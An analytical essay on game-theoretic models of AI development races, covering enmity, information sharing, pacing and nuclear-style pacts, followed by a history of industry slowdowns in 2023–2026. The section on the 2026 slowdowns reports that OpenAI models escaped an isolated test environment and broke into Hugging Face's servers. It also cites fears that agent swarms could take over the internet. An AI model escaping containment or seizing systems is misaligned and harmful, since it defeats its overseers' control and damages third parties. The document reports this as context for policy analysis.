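A firm can also learn from its rival. Choi and colleagues study two firms that can each release a technology now or test it privately and decide later. If a firm releases an unsafe technology, it pays for the harm and withdraws the product after one period. If only one firm releases early and its product is safe, it keeps more than half the market when the other enters.

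The payoffs show how a second firm can start a race. Suppose a safe technology earns 1 in each of two periods and an unsafe one costs 4 in liability. The two firms' technologies are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, and private testing finds any danger. A firm that releases early keeps 75% of the market, while firms that release together split both the profits and the liability. The table gives one firm's expected payoff.

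| Chance that the technology is unsafe | Both release now | Releases alone | Waits alone | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **22%** | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| **25%** | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| **30%** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

A company that owned both firms would wait in every row. But at a 22% risk, the separate firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both release now. At 25%, they are in a coordination game, where each releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the fear of missing out. At 30%, each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does.

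The firms behave differently if private tests are less reliable. Suppose tests find only 60% of dangers, an early release secures only 55% of the market, and the risk is 25%. If one firm releases now, the other gets 0.34 by waiting to see what happens and 0.25 by releasing too. If one firm waits, the other gets 0.16 by releasing and 0.06 by waiting. So one firm releases first and the other learns from it. At a risk of 28%, neither firm is willing to release first, even though each would get 0.16 if both released now and almost nothing if both waited.

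Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, because the firms' joint profits would be higher if more of them released early. The public might welcome the caution, since a firm's liability may cover only part of the harm. In their general model, as the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the outcome changes from a race to too little early release, and finally to the firms waiting whether they compete or cooperate.

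When two firms' technologies are similar, each can learn more from the other's experience, but a race can also become more likely. If one firm's product is safe, the other's probably is too, so a firm that waits can expect to face an established competitor. Many firms now build on the same kind of AI model, and for two such firms it is hard to predict whether the second will make the first more hasty or more patient.

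### What lower enmity achieves

In the 2013 model, lowering enmity never increases the risk, but how much it helps depends on what the teams know. In the earlier example of two teams with a *µ* of 1, halving enmity removed the danger when the teams had no information, but only reduced it from 67% to 56% when they had private information.

With private information, some danger remains even among teams that hardly mind losing. Armstrong and colleagues don't point this out, but one can calculate it from their formula. For two teams and a *µ* of 0.5, the risk is

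1 − 1/(3(1 + *e*)).

This gives 83% when enmity is 1, 78% when it is 0.5 and about 67% as it approaches zero. Enmity must be exactly zero for every team to choose total safety without any of them having a reason to cut its precautions.

The weakest teams cause the problem, because a team that is almost certain to lose risks almost nothing by taking less care. Even slight enmity is enough to make it do so. A slightly stronger team then has to take less care too, or it may lose to a less careful rival. The same reasoning applies to each team in turn, up to the strongest.

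As enmity falls, winning matters less, but the teams' scores move closer together, so a team can overtake more rivals with a tiny cut in safety. When enmity is 0.01, a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.396, and a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.198. Their scores are then 0.004 and 0.002, and the weaker team could overtake the stronger by giving up slightly more than 0.002 of its safety. The two effects cancel out almost exactly, so the danger remains.

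We shouldn't expect this of real companies that barely minded losing, because the calculation depends on the model's rule that even the smallest lead always wins.

Very low enmity also changes the effect of extra teams, which can then lower the risk. As enmity approaches zero, each team's safety level approaches its capability, however many rivals it has. The best of five teams is usually more capable, and therefore more careful, than the best of two. With a *µ* of 0.5, the risk is then 58% for five teams and 67% for two. By Armstrong and colleagues' formula, adding a third team to two lowers the risk whenever *µ* is below 1 and enmity is below one seventh, although they write that extra teams will certainly make matters worse when *µ* is low and information is private.

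### Hostile rivals that have fallen behind

In the 2013 model with public information, a wider gap between the two best teams never makes the race more dangerous, because the leader can use its lead to take more care. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, show that a wider gap can make the race more dangerous if the rivals are hostile enough. In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. In each period a state can wait until it knows more, use a modest version it understands fairly well, or use a more powerful version that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up.

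If the states are only moderately hostile, the laggard uses a risky version only if it catches up, so a race with a clear leader is safer than a close one. If they are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a risky version while it is behind, and the danger falls if it draws level. A laggard too far behind to win even by gambling doesn't gamble, however hostile it is. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck are unlikely to cut a corner if they might get caught, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly less far behind can win only by cheating.

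Hostility itself never reduces the danger in this model. Stafford and colleagues suggest that if America were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to take serious risks to develop it first, but Russia might. The gap between the competitors determines whether a hostile state could gain from taking such risks.

This complicates the case for holding a rival back. In 2022 the United States tightened its restrictions on selling semiconductors to China. Such controls make the race safer if they put a hostile state so far behind that it gives up, but more dangerous if they leave it only just close enough to win by taking a large risk. The leader may then take more risk as well. The model doesn't show which case describes the United States and China. To find out, one would have to know both the size of the gap between them and how much risk the laggard would accept to avoid losing.

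Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total danger, an effect they call risk compensation. Suppose a state will accept up to 10 extra percentage points of risk to use a powerful design instead of a modest one. The modest design has a 2% chance of disaster and the powerful one a 20% chance, so the state uses the modest one. Researchers then halve the risk of the powerful design to 10%. The extra risk is now 8 points, so the state switches designs, and the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 10%. If researchers had reduced the risk of the powerful design to 1%, the switch would have lowered the chance of disaster.

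A more hostile state might have used the powerful design from the beginning. Halving that design's risk would then halve the danger, because the state has no riskier design to move to. Safety research is therefore more likely to reduce the danger between bitter enemies than between moderate rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that risk compensation between moderate rivals may weaken or reverse the research's effect. In the 2013 model, research that made precautions take less time could only reduce the danger. Stafford and colleagues instead consider research that makes a given level of power less dangerous, which may tempt a state to use more power.

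### Sharing the prize

The Windfall Clause, the proposed pledge to donate extremely large profits, affects firms' choices in the same way as lower enmity. Bova and colleagues also ask when firms would agree to it. Let *τ* be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let *d* be how bad the firms consider the donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies the value of a safe win by 1 − *τd* and multiplies enmity by

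(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

If firms pledge the whole prize, enmity falls to zero and they take every precaution. Each firm then expects a payoff of 1 − *d*, so the pledge is worth making if it would expect less from racing.

With two firms, an enmity of 0.5, a *µ* of 2 and public information, each firm's expected payoff from the race is 0.58, so both would pledge everything if *d* was at most 0.42. With five firms, the expected payoff falls to 0.33, and each would accept a *d* of up to 0.67. They would then give the prize to causes they liked less than a rival's victory, because the pledge would prevent the disaster. Extra rivals make this race more dangerous, but they also give firms a stronger reason to pledge.

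A firm that already knows it is ahead may sign too. Suppose the leader's advantage allows it a safety level of only 0.5, and *d* is 0.2. If the firms pledge 56% of the prize, the follower has so little to gain by overtaking that the leader can choose total safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.89, even after the donation. But a leader that could already choose total safety would only lose money by signing.

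Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that no firm has to restrain itself alone. Enforcement is harder, because the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money. Bova and colleagues reply that firms gain so much from the clause that they have a strong incentive to find a credible way to commit. However, this incentive doesn't show that such a way exists.

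A generous but incomplete pledge may also achieve little when each firm knows only its own capability. For example, two firms might have an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 0.5, and value donations as highly as their own profits. If they pledge 90% of the prize, enmity falls to 0.1, but the risk falls only from 83% to 70%. With no information about capabilities, the same pledge would cut the risk from 75% to zero.

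States would find it harder to use such a clause, because a government may fear a rival's military power more than it wants the rival's profits. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity between nations by building trust, agreeing on common aims, merging projects and sharing discoveries. Sharing discoveries has a drawback in their model, because it may reveal how capable each side is.

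## Whether knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous

In the 2013 model, a race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model can restrain each other only because each sees what the other is doing. These results conflict less than they seem to because they involve different kinds of information. A rival may learn how capable the others are, whether they have stopped, what they have built but not released, or how to build the technology itself.

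### How capable the others are

Suppose two bitter enemies, with an enmity *e* of 1, compete in the 2013 model with a *µ* of 2. The table shows the risk of disaster for two possible pairs of capabilities.

| Capabilities | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2.0 and 1.9** | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| **1.0 and 0.1** | 0 | 50% | 10% |

With no information, each team thinks it has an even chance of winning, and with these values of *e* and *µ* it takes every precaution.

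With private information, each team chooses a safety level of half its own capability. A team with a capability of 2.0 takes every precaution because it doesn't know that a rival is just behind. A team with a capability of 1.0 takes only half the possible precautions because it fears a stronger rival, although its actual rival is far weaker.

Public information corrects both mistakes, making the uneven race safer and the close one far more dangerous. In the close race, the leader can keep a bitter enemy from overtaking it only by cutting its own safety level to 0.1, the size of its lead.

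According to the abstract of the 2013 report, the danger keeps growing as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The results support only part of this. Having no information is always safest, but Armstrong and colleagues themselves note in the body of the report that public information can be safer than private information. For two teams and a *µ* of at least 1 + *e*, their formulas reduce to a risk of (1 + *e*)²/(3*µ*²) with private information and *e*/*µ* − *e*²/(3*µ*²) with public information. Public information is therefore riskier when

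*µ* > ((1 + *e*)² + *e*²) / (3*e*).

If *e* is 0.5, public information becomes riskier than private information when *µ* exceeds about 1.7. If *e* is 0.1, this happens at about 4.1. If *e* is above about 0.62, public information is riskier at every *µ* that the condition covers.

| Two teams | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| ***e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1** | 56% | 42% |
| ***e* = 0.5, *µ* = 3** | 8.3% | 16% |
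| ***e* = 0.1, *µ* = 3** | 4.5% | 3.3% |

Raising *µ*, the range of capability, reduces risk more when information is private than when it is public. With private information, the winner takes risks only if its capability is low, so both teams have to be weak. With public information, the winner takes risks if the second team is close behind. Doubling *µ* halves the chance that a given team is weak, which cuts the chance that both are weak to a quarter of its previous value, but the chance that the teams are close falls by only about half. If *e* is 0.5 and *µ* rises from 3 to 6, the risk falls from 8.3% to 2.1% with private information and from 16% to 8.1% with public information.

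Low enmity strengthens the case for public information because the leader needs a lead of only *e* to take every precaution. If *e* is 0.1, few races are close enough for the leader to skip any.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know about their capabilities when *µ* and *e* are low, and to keep it private when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Their advice would be hard to follow, because a government would first have to know *µ* and *e*.

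### When luck can decide the winner

The leader in a close race cuts its precautions so sharply because the smallest lead always wins in the 2013 model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the model for two competitors, which they treat as states, but let luck affect the result. If one state's score is *k* higher than the other's, it wins with probability

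1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*)).

The number *m* measures decisiveness, or how strongly a lead in score affects the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 2, 65% if *m* is 6, and 88% if *m* is 20. In the limit of infinite *m*, the state with the higher score always wins, as in the 2013 model.

Two equally capable states show how much difference luck makes. In the 2013 model, they take no precautions if they know they are equal. In the newer model, a tiny cut *ε* raises a state's chance of winning by *mε*/4. Balancing the gain from this against the added danger, as before, gives

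*s* = 2/(*em*), up to a maximum of 1.

Bitter enemies therefore take every precaution if *m* is 2, half of them if *m* is 4, and a tenth if *m* is 20.

Luck makes an uneven race slightly more dangerous. If *m* is 4 in the earlier example, the risk with public information falls from 90% to 50% for the close pair but rises from 10% to 19% for the uneven pair. The stronger state in that pair still takes nearly every precaution, but the weaker one, whose safety level is about 0.34, now wins a quarter of the time.

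Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the same two opposing forces. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut their precautions when they learn they are close. As luck matters more, the harm among close rivals shrinks quickly, because a small cut in precautions then has little effect on who wins. With private information, the eventual winner is usually well ahead, so its behaviour changes more slowly. Public information therefore becomes safer than private information once luck matters enough.

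In the case they plot, where *µ* is 1.44 and *e* is 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only if *m* is above about 6. This threshold would differ for other values of *µ* and *e*. The plotted case is also unusual because the 2013 formulas give exactly the same risk, 49%, for private and public information. Any advantage of privacy must therefore disappear again as *m* becomes very large. Under Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, the risk with no information is zero until *m* reaches about 4.8 and never rises above 20%.

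In their comparison with the 2013 model, both the August 2023 draft by Emery-Xu and colleagues and the journal article give the cut-off for *µ* with (1 + *e*)³ instead of (1 + *e*)². With moderate enmity (*e* = 0.5), the cube puts the cut-off at 2.4 instead of 1.7. Public information would then wrongly appear safer when *µ* is 2, where the risk is 23% with public information and 19% with private information.

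Ignorance also offers less protection if a losing state can cause a disaster, for example by running a dangerous test before its rival finishes. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version where the loser's precautions also count towards the overall safety level. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. For bitter enemies with a *µ* of 2 and no luck, the risk with no information rises from zero to 50% if both states' precautions count equally.

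### The missile gap and Sputnik

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private information with the missile gap of the late 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country's factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". On their account, the Soviet leadership hoped the United States would conclude that it was too far behind to compete. But the Americans couldn't check the boast. Their air force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when the United States learned the actual numbers, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

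The draft concludes that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its capabilities. This is plausible for the years before 1961, but even after the United States learned how weak its rival was, it went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The case also fits the model poorly, because a state with private information in the model knows the range its rival's capability comes from, whereas the Americans had a false estimate that a Soviet bluff had encouraged. The missile gap is better evidence for the danger of false information than for the danger of missing information.

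The Americans received true information in the same month, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority for the American satellite programme until the Soviet launch changed his mind. An American launch failed that December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. This fits the prediction that close rivals speed up when they learn how close they are, though a failed satellite launch endangers far fewer people than the disasters in the model.

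Emery-Xu and colleagues cite South Africa as the opposite case. It built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without provoking a race. Secrecy may have helped, but the example doesn't show that any rival was close enough to race.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and they had begun to put speed ahead of caution. The draft therefore favours openness early in a race and privacy near the end. But a country can't make its rivals forget what it has already told them, and the need to verify that everyone is keeping an agreement may be greatest near the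 end.

### Whether a rival has stopped

States in these models choose their precautions once, so they can't respond to anything they learn later. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms, each of which advances at full speed until it decides to stop for good. Profits and danger depend on the firms' technology much as in the pacing model, but here the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

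If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past the level of technology at which it would stop if its rival had just stopped at the same point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so going further would only add danger.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, while the hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at a rate of 40%. With the profit function in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, both firms stop when the hazard reaches 50%, after about 2.3 years. By then there is a 53% chance that a disaster has already happened. A firm with no rival would run the same risk, so prompt information removes only the extra danger from competition, and the remaining risk may still be higher than people outside the firms would accept.

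If firms learn about each other only after a delay, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival keeps advancing and adding to the danger. When the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which a disaster is certain to happen eventually. Equilibria in which both firms stop still exist, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

The delay needed to sustain an endless race can be long. In Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25, the discount rate is 0.1, and the hazard is 1. If these are yearly rates, the firms face a 63% chance of disaster within a year, and racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. Even if the hazard were barely above 0.5, the level at which stopping together becomes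 worthwhile, the delay would have to exceed five years. With numbers like these, slow news alone is a weak explanation for why firms that trust each other to act sensibly would race forever.

Shorter delays cause a milder problem. Each firm would like to be the last to stop and gain a small lead before it learns that its rival has stopped, which can carry the race past the ceiling. When the delay is short, the possible overrun shrinks roughly in proportion to it.

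### When faster news makes stopping harder

Information has a different effect when firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be either rational or "crazy", meaning that it will never stop, and that neither firm knows which its rival is. The following table shows what two rational firms might do in the same example if each thinks its rival has about an 8% chance of being rational.

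| Average delay before a firm learns of a stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| **3 years** | Both may stop at once, or both may race forever |
| **1 year** | Both race forever |
| **3 months** | The chance that both race forever is at most 56% |

With a delay of three years, the firms can sustain an agreement to stop on the same day. A firm could break the agreement by continuing to race until it had proof that its rival had stopped. But it would face years of danger before the proof arrived, so it does better to stop on time and hope its rival is rational.

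With a delay of one year, the downside of waiting for proof is small enough that both firms would wait, so neither would ever see that proof. Yet the news is still too slow for either firm to stop first and count on the other to follow. With a delay of three months, stopping first is better than joining an endless race, because a rational rival would find out and follow before much more damage was likely.

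The chance of rationality in this example can be as low as 8% because the danger is so large that even a small chance of ending it is valuable. The effect also depends on the rule that a firm can't restart. A firm that could restart might stop for a few months to see whether its rival followed, so it would risk less by stopping first. But Fudenberg and Koh point out that their ceiling would no longer hold if firms could restart, because threats to resume could sustain a longer race as well as an earlier stop.

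Confidence in a rival can sometimes make up for slow news about it. If each firm thought there was a 20% chance that its rival was rational, stopping first would beat racing forever even if news took a year to arrive. Better monitoring is therefore most likely to backfire when firms trust each other just enough to stop together, but not enough to stop first.

### What a rival has built but not released

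A company may have stopped releasing more capable models while still building them internally. Fudenberg and Koh add this possibility to their pacing model, in which firms can slow down or speed up at any time. A new capability stays hidden for a fixed lag *L*, then becomes public when the firm deploys it. Before deployment, it brings neither profits nor danger.

If both firms have agreed to advance only as fast as safety research, a firm that cheats can race at full speed until its rival notices, after a lag of *L*. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because both firms have the same top speed. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more profitable.

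The next table gives the effect for the earlier pacing example, in which *g* is 0.5, with a constant hazard above the safety threshold.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which both firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| **5%** | None |
| **5.5%** | 6 months |
| **6%** | 1 year |
| **10%** | 5.8 years |
| **15% or more** | Any |

If the hazard is below 5%, pacing fails even if the firms see everything. A six-month lag raises the minimum hazard only from 5% to 5.5%, so in this example hidden models are a serious obstacle only when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Lags matter more when AI changes a business faster. If the rates for profits, discounting and the hazard were all four times as high, every lag in the table would be a quarter as long.

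The model may understate the problem because hidden capabilities have no use in it until deployment. A company can use an unreleased model in its own research, which could widen its lead before its rival notices. An unreleased model could also cause a disaster inside the company that built it.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an evaluator working inside the company. Their example is METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Such an evaluator would shorten the time between a breach and a response.

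*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) explains why one-shot and repeated models differ on whether knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous. If rivals act only once, information about each other can change how much risk they take but can't help them enforce a promise. If they act repeatedly, each can make its own restraint depend on the other's, which requires at least some evidence of what the other is doing. Revealing unreleased capabilities is therefore most useful when companies have an agreement to enforce. Without one, it may only convince close rivals that they need to hurry.

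### Trading know-how for restraint

Stafford and Trager examine a pact in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard gives up its own research. They compare it with the treaty that gave countries access to civilian nuclear technology if they did not pursue nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors whether those countries keep their commitments and helps them run nuclear programmes safely.

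In their model, two states can research AI in each period. A discovery brings immediate benefits and may turn out to be transformative AI, which wins the race for the state that finds it. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the pact, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts its own research, the pact ends and the race resumes.

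Both states may gain from the pact. The laggard gets technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes, while the leader ensures that it reaches transformative AI first. Fewer accidents happen, too, because only one state is trying out new technology. But the pact doesn't restrain the leader, so it doesn't support the idea that rivals will stop building advanced AI altogether.

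If ordinary AI brings few benefits, a large enough gap prevents a race, because the laggard either accepts a pact or gives up without one. If the benefits are larger, preventing a race may require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of catching up. A leader three discoveries ahead prefers to keep everything for itself because it will probably win anyway. Both accept the pact only when the gap is two discoveries.

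Higher stakes can make the pact easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager lower the penalty for losing the race in this example from 4 to 1, the laggard becomes willing to cooperate at any gap, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to share at all.

The leader could offer money instead. But a laggard that took the money and stopped researching would fall further behind with every discovery the leader made, until it could no longer threaten to race and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before the gap gets so wide. The leader will then stop paying even earlier, and the deal may fail from the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to remain credible. Stafford and Trager find cases in which sharing works and payments fail, but also cases in which only payments work.

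Some pacts survive even if one side can't see what the other is doing. A laggard might research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. It may choose not to if transformative AI is probably far away, or if accidents, which would expose its work, are likely or severe. A leader might instead hide its discoveries. The pact can address this by requiring the leader to share one discovery every few periods. But an unlucky leader may have nothing to share, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating, so the pact can collapse even when neither side cheats. Stafford and Trager study these two problems separately, so they don't show that a pact would hold if neither side could see the other.

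The nuclear treaty partly supports Stafford and Trager's argument. The American and Soviet draft only barred other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Many of them objected, and the final treaty of 1968 also promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy had warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear states. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons today, but only nine have them. Security guarantees from allies probably explain some of this restraint. Stafford and Trager also cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

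A similar pact for AI would face a harder version of this problem. Nuclear inspectors can look for the enrichment and reprocessing that turn civilian materials into weapons, but in Stafford and Trager's model, ordinary and transformative AI lie on the same path, so each discovery the leader shares also brings the laggard nearer to the breakthrough. The gap stays the same while both sides advance, so if the pact collapsed late, the race would resume with both states much closer to the breakthrough.

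### What rivals should be able to see

The models' results support giving rivals the information they need to keep an agreement, but being much more careful with information that only shows who is ahead.

| What a rival learns | When it is likely to help | When it is likely to harm |
|---|---|---|
| **How capable the others are** | Capabilities are far apart, enmity is low or luck matters a lot | Hostile rivals are close and a small lead is decisive |
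| **Whether others have stopped** | The news is quick enough, or trust high enough, for one side to stop first | Faster news tempts distrustful rivals to wait for proof |
| **What others have built but not released** | Rivals have agreed to slow down and can respond to a breach | Close rivals have no agreement |
| **How to build the technology** | The laggard gives up its own research in return | The laggard keeps racing and the gap narrows |

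An inspector could tell each company whether its rivals were within an agreed limit without publishing their test scores or how they achieved them. The companies could then respond to cheating without constantly learning who was slightly ahead. But if every company were known to be just below the limit, they would all know that the race was close, and a reported breach could restart it. The companies would therefore need to agree in advance on a response that gave the cheat a reason to return to the limit, such as temporarily losing access to computing power, so that a single breach didn't have to end the agreement.

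## What AI developers and governments have done under competition

Between 2023 and 2026 the leading AI companies called for restraint increasingly often, and a few briefly practised it, but they all kept building. Their record is relevant to all three of Vinge's claims but can't settle any of them, because the companies all had rivals throughout. Nobody can observe how long OpenAI would have tested a model, or whether Anthropic would have trained one at all, if no one else had been building AI.

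### Would they stop if everyone did?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked if he would call for a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and take their answers to suggest that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

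That would put the firms in a coordination game, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also advocate a pause that bound everyone. It would have been more revealing to ask whether either man would continue after his rivals had stopped.

Amodei (2026) is closer to Vinge in *The Adolescence of Technology*, from the same month, where he calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that the essay rules out doing much on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. A person can consistently want everyone to pause and be sure that they won't, which is roughly the position of the frightened governments Vinge describes.

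In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter describing the same pressure, which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. According to the letter, each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. The letter is testimony from people who see the pressure firsthand, but it doesn't measure how strong that pressure is.

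Competition may not explain why the companies ignored earlier calls to stop. In 2023 an open letter proposed a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised it for missing most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed, according to Inc. Russia. Amodei objected that nobody would have known what to do with the time. He compares studying the dangers of advanced AI on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology in bacteria. If he is right, even a company with no rivals would have had little reason to stop in 2023.

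### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. In August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause was partial. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on models that OpenAI meant to deploy. The largest planned training run stayed on hold. As the PYMNTS headline indicates, Meta was speeding up.

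The preemption game doesn't explain well why OpenAI changed course, because in that game a warning shot doesn't change any player's choice. The pacing model fits better, since a higher hazard gives players a reason to wait. But a more ordinary explanation is that a company whose models break into someone else's servers may face lawsuits and lose customers, which is reason enough to slow down.

In September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet. His plan has three steps, which depend on rivals to different degrees:

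- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step suggests another reason companies that want to slow down together might not. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Altman had said in July that the main difficulty was finding a mechanism that didn't look like collusion or shut smaller competitors out. The models don't include this legal constraint. Firms in them fail to cooperate only because they gain by cheating or distrust each other.

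Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, soon expressed support. Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and to improve alignment. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable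 ones.

Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The field probably loses less time, because Anthropic continues its smaller experiments during the delay and its rivals are not required to stop. A company that holds back alone can therefore give up much of its lead without slowing the frontier much.

The delay resembles the pacing equilibrium, in which the leader waits for safety research while its followers catch up. It would also make sense for a company whose security had simply not kept up with its growth. Stolen weights would give a rival the results of very expensive research, so competition rewards some of the work that Anthropic slowed down to do.

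*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, is less favorable to Anthropic. The company's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The post argues that after Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, the company presented the same delay to the public as leadership on safety. Outsiders can't check that anything was delayed, because they never saw the original starting date and won't see the new one. The post accepts that something probably was, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models in November.

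OpenAI replied within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, says this echoed Anthropic's call. But proposing future limits is not the same as matching Anthropic's delay, and a few days are too short to show how rivals will respond.

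None of these episodes shows a company abstaining. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on rivals. The other two would also lead a company with no competitors to build AI, so Anthropic's decision to continue is weak evidence for the participation claim, which concerns developers who continue despite fearing the result.

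Amodei's position is also hard to reconcile with his answer at Davos, unless in November he meant a pause that China didn't join. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads him that way and asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's reply would show whether he shares the preferences of Vinge's governments or wants the technology built.

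### What happened to the promises

Competition has not stopped companies from making safety commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Many of the frameworks rely on if-then commitments, such as a commitment to add certain safeguards if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that their models had this ability.

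The developers released the models anyway, with the extra protection. This fits the narrower version of the safety claim, that competition weakens only the precautions that slow developers more than they build trust. Filtering dangerous questions slows a company little, but a promise to stop training could make it fall behind in the race, and such promises have proved less durable.

Anthropic's commitments are the clearest example. In May 2025 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that ties its safeguards to its models' abilities. Outside observers thought the revision weakened several commitments, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no external body could object or demand a justification. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. By June, according to Tech Trenches, it had pledged to slow down only if every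 rival did the same. The Center for AI Safety criticized the February decision in a public statement that November.

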